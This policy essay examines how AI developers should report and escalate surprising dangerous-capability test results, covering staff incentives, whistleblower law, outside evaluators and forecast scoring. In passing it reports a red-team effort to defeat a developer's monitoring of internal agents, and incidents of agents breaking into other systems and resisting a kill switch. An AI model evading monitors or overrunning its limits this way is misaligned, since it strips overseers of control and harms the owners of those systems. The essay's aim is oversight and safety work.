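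They want the assessments to run continuously and the evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A senior employee responsible for safety would have to answer for the company's response. If a serious concern remained unresolved, the evaluators would take it to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matured, the evaluators would take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body if the company's governance had failed to deal with them.

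The early evidence is encouraging but limited. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but only after the damage had occurred. Neither visit tested whether an evaluator could take an urgent concern beyond management.

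If evaluators go to the board before they go to the government, the company has a chance to correct a mistake and the evaluators have a better-informed audience. This step also takes time, and in July OpenAI had only six days between its last early warning and the breach. An agreement could limit the delay by giving the board a day or two to respond to an urgent concern, after which the evaluators would be free to contact the government.

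The proposal also doesn't fully cover surprising passes. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment. This minimum leaves out dangerous-capability evaluations, although they want evaluators to look more widely in future. A developer could close the gap by copying its embedded evaluators on every provisional notice.

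### Criteria for international escalation

Gomez and colleagues ask when an incident in one country should concern others. They propose eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. Did the model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of the model?
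4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. Has recognised harm occurred, and is it severe?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor then discards the case, alerts other countries to it, or escalates it for international coordination. The assessor escalates any event that meets the third criterion, even if nobody has yet confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

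In a trial of the criteria on ten incidents, five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used AI. Two led to alerts, and the assessors discarded three. The discarded incidents included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a failure to escalate a credible warning. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part.

Ten incidents chosen by the people who designed the criteria cannot show how often the criteria would miss something important or raise a false alarm. Some results also depended on judgement. Two cases, involving sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users, led to escalation because the assessors added many smaller harms together, although neither case reached the required severity in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions.

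Under these criteria, the confirmed pass in the invented case would probably not be escalated, because it is a cyber capability seen in a closed test and no incident has occurred. Gomez and colleagues say that internal evaluations may identify dangers earlier, but that the question of escalation arises when people see those dangers in actual use. Escalation would be more likely in the version where the model breaks into a supplier's server, because that could count as a loss of control.

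The fourth criterion, which groups incidents with a common cause, would help in cases like OpenAI's. The company dismissed the wiki takeover partly because it resembled earlier behaviour, but under this criterion the resemblance would have been a reason to take it more seriously. An assessor who considered the wiki, Medicare files and Hugging Face incidents together would have seen agents repeatedly getting into other people's systems.

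### Objections to early notice

A developer has good reason to hesitate before telling outsiders about an unconfirmed result. Each new recipient could leak it, and thieves might learn from a leak which model is worth stealing. Confidentiality rules reduce this risk but don't remove it. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public-records law and restricted the summaries to people who need them. But it allowed officials to share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government once they have considered the risks to security and trade secrets.

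Dangerous technical detail is easier to control, because developers can leave it out of an outside notice, as they do with the internal one. California's incident form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the event involved internal use. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four items for New York. A notice about a surprising pass could be just as brief.

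False alarms are a more serious objection. At the earlier rate of two false passes per checkpoint, five developers that each tested ten checkpoints a year would record about 100 false passes a year. A testing institute could handle the resulting two notices a week, but a minister's office would soon ignore them. If developers waited to send notices until someone had read the transcript, and this caught four out of five false passes, the total would fall to about 20.

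A developer can use the earlier comparison of losses to decide when that wait is worthwhile. If missing a real danger is again counted as a loss of 50 units and sending a testing institute a false notice as a loss of 5, the developer should send the notice when the probability of danger is above 5/55, or about 9%. If a pause has already prevented 40 of the 50 units, the threshold rises to 5/15, or about 33%. After the first pass, the chance that the model could harm a real company was about 20%. That is below the higher threshold, so a developer that has locked down the checkpoint can justify spending a day on the transcript before sending the notice. If staff are still using the model, the 9% threshold applies and the wait isn't justified.

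These figures assume that the institute only receives the notice. If it can also rebuild the network or supply an expert, early notice helps the team find out whether the pass is genuine, which justifies spending more of the institute's time on false alarms.

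## What makes staff report, delay or stay silent

If nobody mentions that a model passed a task, no testing institute can check the result. In the invented case, the engineer who opened the log helped write to three senior colleagues that morning. She could instead have rerun the task without telling anyone, or told a manager who asked her to wait until after the next launch.

Rerunning a test before telling anyone can hide a genuine result, even though it looks like ordinary care. If a staff member reports a pass only when the model passes again on the rerun, and a capable model succeeds 60% of the time, she will fail to report 40% of genuine first passes. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, she will miss 70%.

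### What the engineer stands to gain or lose

The earlier comparison of losses treated the developer as a single decision-maker, but the engineer has her own interests. Let p be the probability that the pass is genuine, c the cost to her of a false alarm, b the credit she would get for a genuine finding, and d the blame she can expect if she keeps quiet about one. She gains by reporting when

p × (b + d) > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c + d).

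Suppose she loses 1 from the embarrassment of a false alarm and gets no credit for a real one. She would lose 20 in blame if she were caught hiding a genuine pass, but the chance of being caught is only 10%, so d is 2. Her threshold for reporting is then about 33%. With the illustrative losses used earlier, the developer would want a provisional notice whenever p is above about 0.2%. At 39% she would still report the pass, but if something suspicious then lowered her estimate to 20%, she would have a selfish reason to say nothing.

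Fear of retaliation can matter even when retaliation is rare. If an employee has a 1% chance of losing a job she values at 200 units, her expected loss is 2 units. If she faces that risk only when she raises a false alarm, how sure she must be that the pass is genuine before she gains by reporting rises to 60%. If she faces it whether or not the pass is genuine, she never gains by reporting, however sure she is.

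Credit lowers the threshold for reporting. If a genuine finding earns her 10 and she doesn't fear for her job, the threshold falls to about 8%. But if colleagues admire a dramatic message before anyone has checked it, even a false alarm benefits her, so she has a reason to report every oddity and leave someone else to check the transcript.

A public warning can reward staff with a far larger audience than a careful note to a security officer. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, an engineer who judges them by their public tone will underestimate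 how seriously they would take her report.

### The manager and the company

A manager with a launch date to meet will have to explain a delay soon, whereas the harm from a missed danger may come much later and fall on strangers. Without suppressing the result, the manager can ask for another rerun, then a second opinion, then a fresh look after the weekend. Each request is reasonable, but together they can postpone notice of the result until the model is out.

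David Robinson has described this kind of pressure at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches before resigning after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the company's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". A manager who shares that optimism sees little reason to delay a launch because of an unconfirmed pass.

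OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" in a post that thezvi quoted. But an OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended the company's practice of releasing models and learning from their use as a "massive success".

Robinson's essay is good evidence about the pace of work, because he was responsible for documents that had to be ready for each launch. It is weaker evidence about concealment. He cites failures such as the Hugging Face break-in and a "kill switch" that did not stop an agent, but in neither case was the failure that a manager hid a test result. He had also decided to leave, and people who were content with the culture had less reason to write about it.

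Each resignation like Robinson's removes someone who would probably have spoken up about the next surprising result. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. People had been leaving OpenAI and Anthropic over similar worries since at least February, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

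The company as a whole faces competition. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a choice between slowing down, which risks falling behind, and pressing ahead, which risks a loss of control. A developer that pauses alone bears the whole commercial cost, while everyone shares the benefit.

Shares give staff a personal stake in that competition. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop using agreements that could take away departing workers' equity if they criticised the company. ABC7 Chicago's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* reported that OpenAI had already released its former employees from such agreements. But a delayed launch could still make current employees' shares less valuable. Some online commenters criticised Robinson on this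 point, demanding that anyone who leaves OpenAI or another AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold.

Shares probably have little effect on the engineer's first message, because a private note to three colleagues will not move the share price. They matter more to the executives who would have to announce a delay. Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* notes that its prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors. Executives can more easily tell investors about a general danger than about a model passing a particular dangerous-capability test, which might delay the next product.

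Companies also have a reason to exaggerate dangerous capabilities, since a model that is dangerously good at hacking must be good at programming. Coxon felt he had to say that the fears were "not a marketing stunt". A company can therefore welcome an evaluation result in a launch announcement, once the safeguards are ready, that would have been very unwelcome three weeks earlier.

### Unequal scrutiny

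People usually look harder for reasons to doubt a result they dislike than one they like. If a model passes a test and that could delay a launch, staff review the transcripts, rebuild the network and bring in a second grader, but they record a failure that lets the launch go ahead without further checks.

This can distort the overall picture even if everyone checks results honestly. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 dangerous tasks, of which it can do 10. The model fails 30% of the tasks it can do and gets a false pass on 5% of those it can't, so the log contains 7 genuine passes and, on average, 4.5 false ones. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the results they examine.

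| What reviewers examine | Tasks the model appears able to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 |
| Passes only | 7.9 |
| Passes and failures | 10.3 |

The true figure is 10. Checking only the passes changes the estimate from 15% too high to 21% too low, yet the developer could truthfully describe its passes as unusually well verified.

The bias can also favor a higher score. An evaluator who hopes to publish a striking finding, or who has already warned that the model is dangerous, may check the failures for refusals and broken tools but accept the passes without checking them. In the same example, checking only the failures gives 13.9 tasks.

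### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, citing the Wall Street Journal. It also said the case involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. All three had recently posted warnings about AI. Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

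The three fired researchers say that OpenAI gave them its reasons only orally. *3 名遭解雇 OpenAI 研究员发公开信，称公司做法或引发“寒蝉效应”*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI accused Wang of accessing an executive's email and told Balesni that he had talked too much with outside safety organisations. Korbak says he heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports his reply that talking to METR was his job. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers say that Wang accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive, and that they had coordinated with board members and top executives on their outside contacts.

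OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The statement does not say what the further breach was. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* reports that the BBC also understood that the three had not been fired for raising concerns, but it does not give the source of that understanding. Achiam argued that the type of information mattered a great deal and that OpenAI had disclosed too little about it.

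Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have had a serious reason that it could not lawfully or decently publish. But if the engineer in the invented case worked there, she would have to decide with the same information as outsiders. If she can't tell which conversation led to Korbak losing his job, she may avoid all such conversations.

The researchers write in their letter that they fear their former colleagues are now "afraid to speak", though they no longer work at OpenAI and cannot observe this themselves. In a memo quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, a research executive told staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers also ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that clear rules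 on this would be a key early test. OpenAI could publish such rules without reopening the three cases.

In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

### The November report from unnamed staff

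*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

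Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it may slow down or hold back even when this is to its disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements, published six days earlier, that could slow its releases. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) says that they include stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. These are real sacrifices, and they count against the idea that executives always put the launch first.

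But OpenAI kept launching other models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use a week before the article appeared. Exame also stresses that Axios had reported debates, and that neither company had decided to withhold its whole next generation of models.

Mills's two dozen sources show that the worry exists, but not how common it is. Wang had guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a July letter on pacing AI development were 8–10% of all staff at leading developers, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Mills does not say how many of her sources worked at each company, and she does not report that anyone had hidden an evaluation result. Her sources feared what executives would do with risks they already knew about.

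The July letter shows that many employees will publicly sign on to a general concern. But Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it, and it did not call for an immediate slowdown. Signing a letter alongside one's boss takes less courage than being the only person whose finding delays a launch.

Bad publicity can make executives more cautious about what staff write down. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price for the first time on the morning the Axios article was published. Nothing shows that the article caused the fall, but an executive who suspects it did may want fewer alarming messages in the company's files.

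### What the law and company policies protect

California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluation engineer should qualify, but a programmer who happens to notice something odd in a log might not.

A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

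An unconfirmed result can qualify, because reasonable cause does not require proof. Showing enough danger is harder. In the invented case, the chance that the model could harm a real company was about 20%, and an attack on one company would usually do far less harm than what SB 53 defines as a catastrophic risk. If the checkpoint is locked down, a pass on a simulated network probably isn't enough. The engineer's case would be much stronger if the model were already working on company systems and her manager had refused to restrict it.

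The staff member would have a stronger case if the developer's own safety framework contained the one-hour reporting rule suggested earlier. A manager who blocked the notice would then be breaking a published commitment and, at a large developer, the Act too, and the staff member would no longer have to judge whether the danger was catastrophic.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, which staff can use if they believe in good faith that the danger exists. Developers must send the person who made the report monthly updates and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. This schedule suits a complaint about a policy violation better than a test result that needs attention within hours.

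SB 53 does not list METR or the UK's AISI as recipients of protected reports, so an employee who takes a result directly to either cannot rely on this protection. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This burden of proof helps employees most when the employer cites a breach of confidentiality, though a court case could take years.

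Company policies are broader and less certain. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since at least 2024, and in October it promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It has not said whether a false alarm counts as such a mistake, though it could clarify this by adding a sentence to its policy.

### Equal checks, fixed in advance

The simplest remedy for unequal scrutiny is to decide before the test which results to review and how. Reviewers would take the same first steps for every surprising result, whether a pass or a failure. There are too many other failures to review them all. The earlier example has 88.5 of them on average, only 3 of them false, so a random sample of 20 would have about a 50% chance of including a false one. Reviewers would do better to choose failures on tasks that are close to a threshold or similar to ones the model passed.

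There seems to be no direct test of this in AI evaluation, but medicine offers some support. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government showed a significant benefit before 2000, compared with 2 of 25 after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over those years, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously been free to choose which result to emphasise.

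### Protection for honest mistakes

Aviation has the longest experience in encouraging people to report problems without fear. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

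The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA has therefore run the programme since 1976, as the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The regulator waives penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents or deliberate acts.

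The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will report when they trust the recipient, although some pilots may file mainly for the legal protection. It is weaker evidence about safety, because reporting is voluntary and the number of reports therefore does not measure how often a problem occurs. No experiment has isolated the system's effect on accidents.

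A reporting scheme for AI based on anonymity and immunity would face two difficulties. First, few companies train the most capable models, so a report of an unexpected hacking result could reveal its source even without names. Second, an engineer who sees a model unexpectedly pass a test usually has no mistake of her own to confess, but fears annoying people who want to launch the model. She needs a written promise that a false alarm will not affect her pay, promotion or assignments if she reported what she saw and how unsure she was.

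That condition also discourages over-reporting. The developer can protect everyone who reports honestly but give credit only for clear evidence, including evidence that the reporter's own alarm was false. In the formula, c falls to almost zero, but staff get no extra credit for making a report dramatic.

### Someone else to tell

The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the July incident wrote to executives, who told them that the tests had to proceed quickly. Letting staff bypass their manager to raise a concern helps little if the people who receive it are working to the same deadline.

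Embedded evaluators could give staff another way to report. Charnock and colleagues propose giving these evaluators access to staff through interviews, meetings and messaging channels, which would let an engineer mention a strange result without filing a complaint. Whether she feels safe doing so depends on how the company treats such conversations. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. If it wants its staff to talk to these assessors, it will have to tell staff clearly what information they may share.

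Reviewers' pay also needs to be independent of the launch. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took a random group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a set fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions.

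The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pay mattered by itself. An AI developer could copy all of these changes by drawing its reviewers from a pool, paying them a salary without shares or launch bonuses, and having another group recheck some of their verdicts. Outside evaluators need similar protection, because those who depend on the developer to invite them back have a reason to soften their criticism.

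### Drills with planted results

A developer can test its own reporting by planting an unexpected pass in an evaluation log and timing how long it takes to reach the people designated to receive such reports. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine. No published result shows how often an AI evaluation team would report a planted pass.

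Some of the passes planted in a drill should look genuine and others should have an obvious leak, so that the drill also catches people who raise an alarm without reading anything. One senior person outside the team has to know about each drill and stop it before anyone halts a real training run or writes to a government. Staff should know that drills take place, but not when, and must treat every pass as real until someone tells them otherwise.

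A few successful drills would not prove much. If the team reported all 12 planted passes within an hour, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. One failure would be more informative, because the developer could ask the person who kept quiet what had worried them.

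## Recording forecasts and correcting them after a surprise

A planted pass can test whether staff report surprises, but only if somebody on the team expected the model to fail. People don't reliably remember what they expected, because once they know a result, they tend to feel that they saw it coming. An engineer who was astonished by a pass on Monday may sincerely believe by Thursday that it was always likely. If she wrote down a probability before the test, her colleagues can use it to judge how surprised they should be.

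### What to write down

The team in the invented case recorded a 5% chance that the model was capable of completing the attack. People could disagree about what "capable" means, because one person might count a single success in 50 runs and another might not. That forecast also differs from the chance of a recorded pass on a single run. With the rates used earlier (a recorded pass in 60% of runs for a capable model and 5% for any other), that chance was 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 8%.

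The team could have made a fuller record in a few minutes:

- Event: In ten runs, the model reaches the database at least once, and a reviewer from another team judges that pass genuine.
- Model: The checkpoint saved on 2 March.
- Elicitation: Up to 100 million tokens per run, the standard tools, no hints and no safeguards.
- Deadline: The reviewer decides by 31 March.
- Probability: 5%.
- Author: The evaluation lead, on 3 March, before the first run.
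- Reasons: The previous model never got past the second machine.

If someone later raises the token budget tenfold, this forecast no longer applies, and the lead should make a new one before the run starts. AISI is similarly precise about its cyber results. For example, it estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite.

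Broader events are much harder to define. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI progress would triple in speed. To make the question checkable, they measured progress by "effective compute", which combines spending on computing power with improvements in algorithms. Progress would count as tripling if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Even with this definition, some participants seemed to interpret the question differently.

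### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better on both measures.

| Forecast | Brier, event occurs | Brier, no event | Log loss, event occurs | Log loss, no event |
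|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

When a model unexpectedly passes a task, a person who forecast a 20% chance scores far better on that task than one who forecast 2%. Over many tasks, the order can reverse. Suppose both people gave those same forecasts for each of 50 tasks, and the model passed one. The average Brier score would be about 0.02 for the 2% forecaster and 0.05 for the 20% forecaster. The 20% forecaster would have the better Brier score only if the model passed at least six of the 50 tasks, and the better log loss only if it passed at least five.

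Both rules reward honesty. If a forecaster believes that the true probability is q but writes down p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, so she does best by setting p equal to q. Log loss has the same property.

The Brier score and log loss differ most for very low forecasts. If an event occurs, the Brier score is 0.998 for a forecast of 0.1% and 0.96 for a forecast of 2%, which is a small difference. The log loss is 6.91 for the first forecast and 3.91 for the second. A developer might take different precautions at 0.1% and at 2%, so log loss is more useful for rare dangers. Log loss is infinite if an event occurs after a forecast of zero, so forecasters have good reason never to forecast zero.

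### One surprise among many forecasts

A surprising pass doesn't prove that the team's forecasts are bad. If a team makes 50 independent forecasts of 2%, and every one of them is exactly right, the chance that at least one of the events occurs is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The chance of two or more surprises is about 26%, and of four or more about 2%. Four surprises would therefore be a good reason to distrust the forecasts if the forecasts were independent, but those about a single checkpoint usually aren't. A model that is unexpectedly good at finding passwords may pass four network tasks for that one reason, so the team would have made only one forecasting mistake. Surprises spread over several unrelated models and subjects are better evidence of poor calibration, meaning that events occur more or less often than the forecast probabilities imply.

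In a real case close to the 2% example, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI reached that level in July 2025, so the Brier scores are about 0.95 and 0.84. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checked forecasts from a 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had since resolved, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress in general. That pattern is a much stronger reason to raise the next forecast than the Olympiad result alone, which might have been bad luck.

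### What to change after a verified pass

The team should leave its forecast unscored until the reviewer reaches a verdict. If the model copied a leaked string, the run is void and the forecast stays open. If the pass is genuine, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log loss of 3.00. Scoring the first log entry would penalise forecasters for faults in the test, and few people would remember to correct the score afterwards.

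A genuine pass should also change forecasts for tasks that nobody has run yet. Suppose the team had thought there was a 90% chance that the model was in line with earlier ones, with a 2% chance of being able to do each hard network task, and a 10% chance that it was well ahead of them, with a 32% chance for each. Together these give the original forecast:

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 5%.

After one genuine pass, the probability that the model is well ahead rises to 0.032/0.05, or 64%. The forecast for the next network task becomes

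0.36 × 0.02 + 0.64 × 0.32 ≈ 21%.

If a team corrected only its forecast for the task the model had passed, it would still be forecasting a 5% chance of the model passing a similar task. The team would probably be surprised again within weeks.

Forecasters can work out how much a result would change their forecasts before a test is run, when they have no result to explain away. In the METR pilot, eight experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters rose to 18%. Both groups thought they would learn little from a superhuman score on a benchmark of day-long research tasks, since many already expected one by 2027. With so few participants the figures are only suggestive, but the exercise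 showed that the test using month-long projects was the one worth running.

Forecasts made in this way are useful only if people go back to them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of how well they troubleshoot experiments. OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. Yet when the institute later surveyed another panel, the median was again 0.3%. The panels and the exact definitions differed, and the second panel may have thought that safeguards offset the danger, so the results don't show that individuals failed to update. But the news seems to have had less effect than the earlier experts said it would.

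The team should also bring the next test forward. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a developer can miss a dangerous capability that follows its milder precursor more closely than expected, because the model gets from one to the other between two scheduled tests. If a developer tests every six months, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.7 between tests if they double every eight months, and by about 2.4 if they double every 4.7 months. To keep the growth at 1.7 at the faster rate, it would have to test roughly every three and a half months. More frequent testing won't help if the dangerous capability appears at the same time as its precursor, which Barnett and Thiergart also consider possible.

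Fixed dates may be the wrong trigger for evaluations, since a new checkpoint of Mythos Preview improved on the old one without a new release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers these risks, lets companies base the timing of lighter evaluations on training compute, stage of development or a change in the model's access and tools.

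The team should keep the old forecast, with its date and author, and write the new one beside it. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts about AI, gives an example. One of the project's forecasters moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The post gives both dates and lists reasons for the change, including results from three new models and a switch to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measure. Readers can see that part of the revision came from the change of measure.

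### Forecasts that serve another purpose

A low forecast can become an excuse for weaker testing. If a developer runs its most expensive tests only on tasks that at least one forecaster gives the model a 5% chance or more of completing, a manager who is short of time has a reason to welcome a forecast of 3%. Without the test, nobody will discover if the forecast was wrong. A developer can guard against this by giving the full test to a random sample of the tasks that forecasters rated least likely to succeed, and to every task where success would be especially dangerous.

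An evaluator who protects herself by giving every dangerous task a 20% chance will never have to explain why she missed something, but scoring her forecasts would reveal the exaggeration quite quickly. If the true chance were 20% each time, the chance of seeing no events in 50 independent tasks would be about 1 in 70,000. Understated forecasts are much harder to catch. If an evaluator believes the chance is 2% but writes 0.4%, one surprise in 50 tasks isn't enough to show that she understated it, because there would be about an 18% chance of at least one event even if 0.4% were correct.

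The most respectable way to distort a forecast is to add a safety margin. An evaluator who believes the probability is 5% may write 15%. After the first pass, the same calculation that would have raised 5% to 39% raises 15% to 68%. With the illustrative losses used earlier, the developer should raise a company-wide alarm above 67%. The padding would therefore trigger an alarm that the evaluator's real estimate would not, and the people receiving it would have no way of knowing. If the security officer adds a margin of her own, the figure rises further. An executive who has learned that evaluators pad their numbers may start dividing all of them by three, even those that haven't been padded.

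Caution belongs in the team's rule for acting rather than in its forecast. The team can leave its forecast at 5% and agree to stop risky work whenever the probability is above 2%. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy, keeps the two separate. It sets conservative score thresholds for triggering stronger measures, then has the developer forecast how much training compute a model would need to exceed them.

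The EU's Code also treats forecasts and safety margins separately. Companies that sign it estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, puts these estimates in their own section. Companies apply the safety margin later, when they judge whether a model's risk is acceptable, and they have to consider, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

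A company can't assess that accuracy without a record of its old forecasts. If its models have reached each new tier eight months earlier than it predicted, on average, it should make its next forecast eight months earlier to correct for this bias. The margin then has to cover only cases where a model reaches a tier even earlier than the corrected forecast. Signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework that contains these estimates, so the office could check their accuracy. Outsiders could do the same only if companies published the estimates.

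### How forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example from LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025, the median expert on its panel expected the best model to score 14% on the benchmark's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

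The benchmark's problems change, so later scores could be lower, though the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. A commenter on the post pointed out that the set had 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, and none had solved more than one. With only 15 problems, the 95% Wilson interval around 33% runs from about 15% to 58%, so the result is a rough guide to how much better the model was. But the panel was predicting the score itself, and its median forecast was off by several years, though the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from the median, because it doesn't show how unlikely the panel thought a score of 33% was.

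The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate began to look too low even sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

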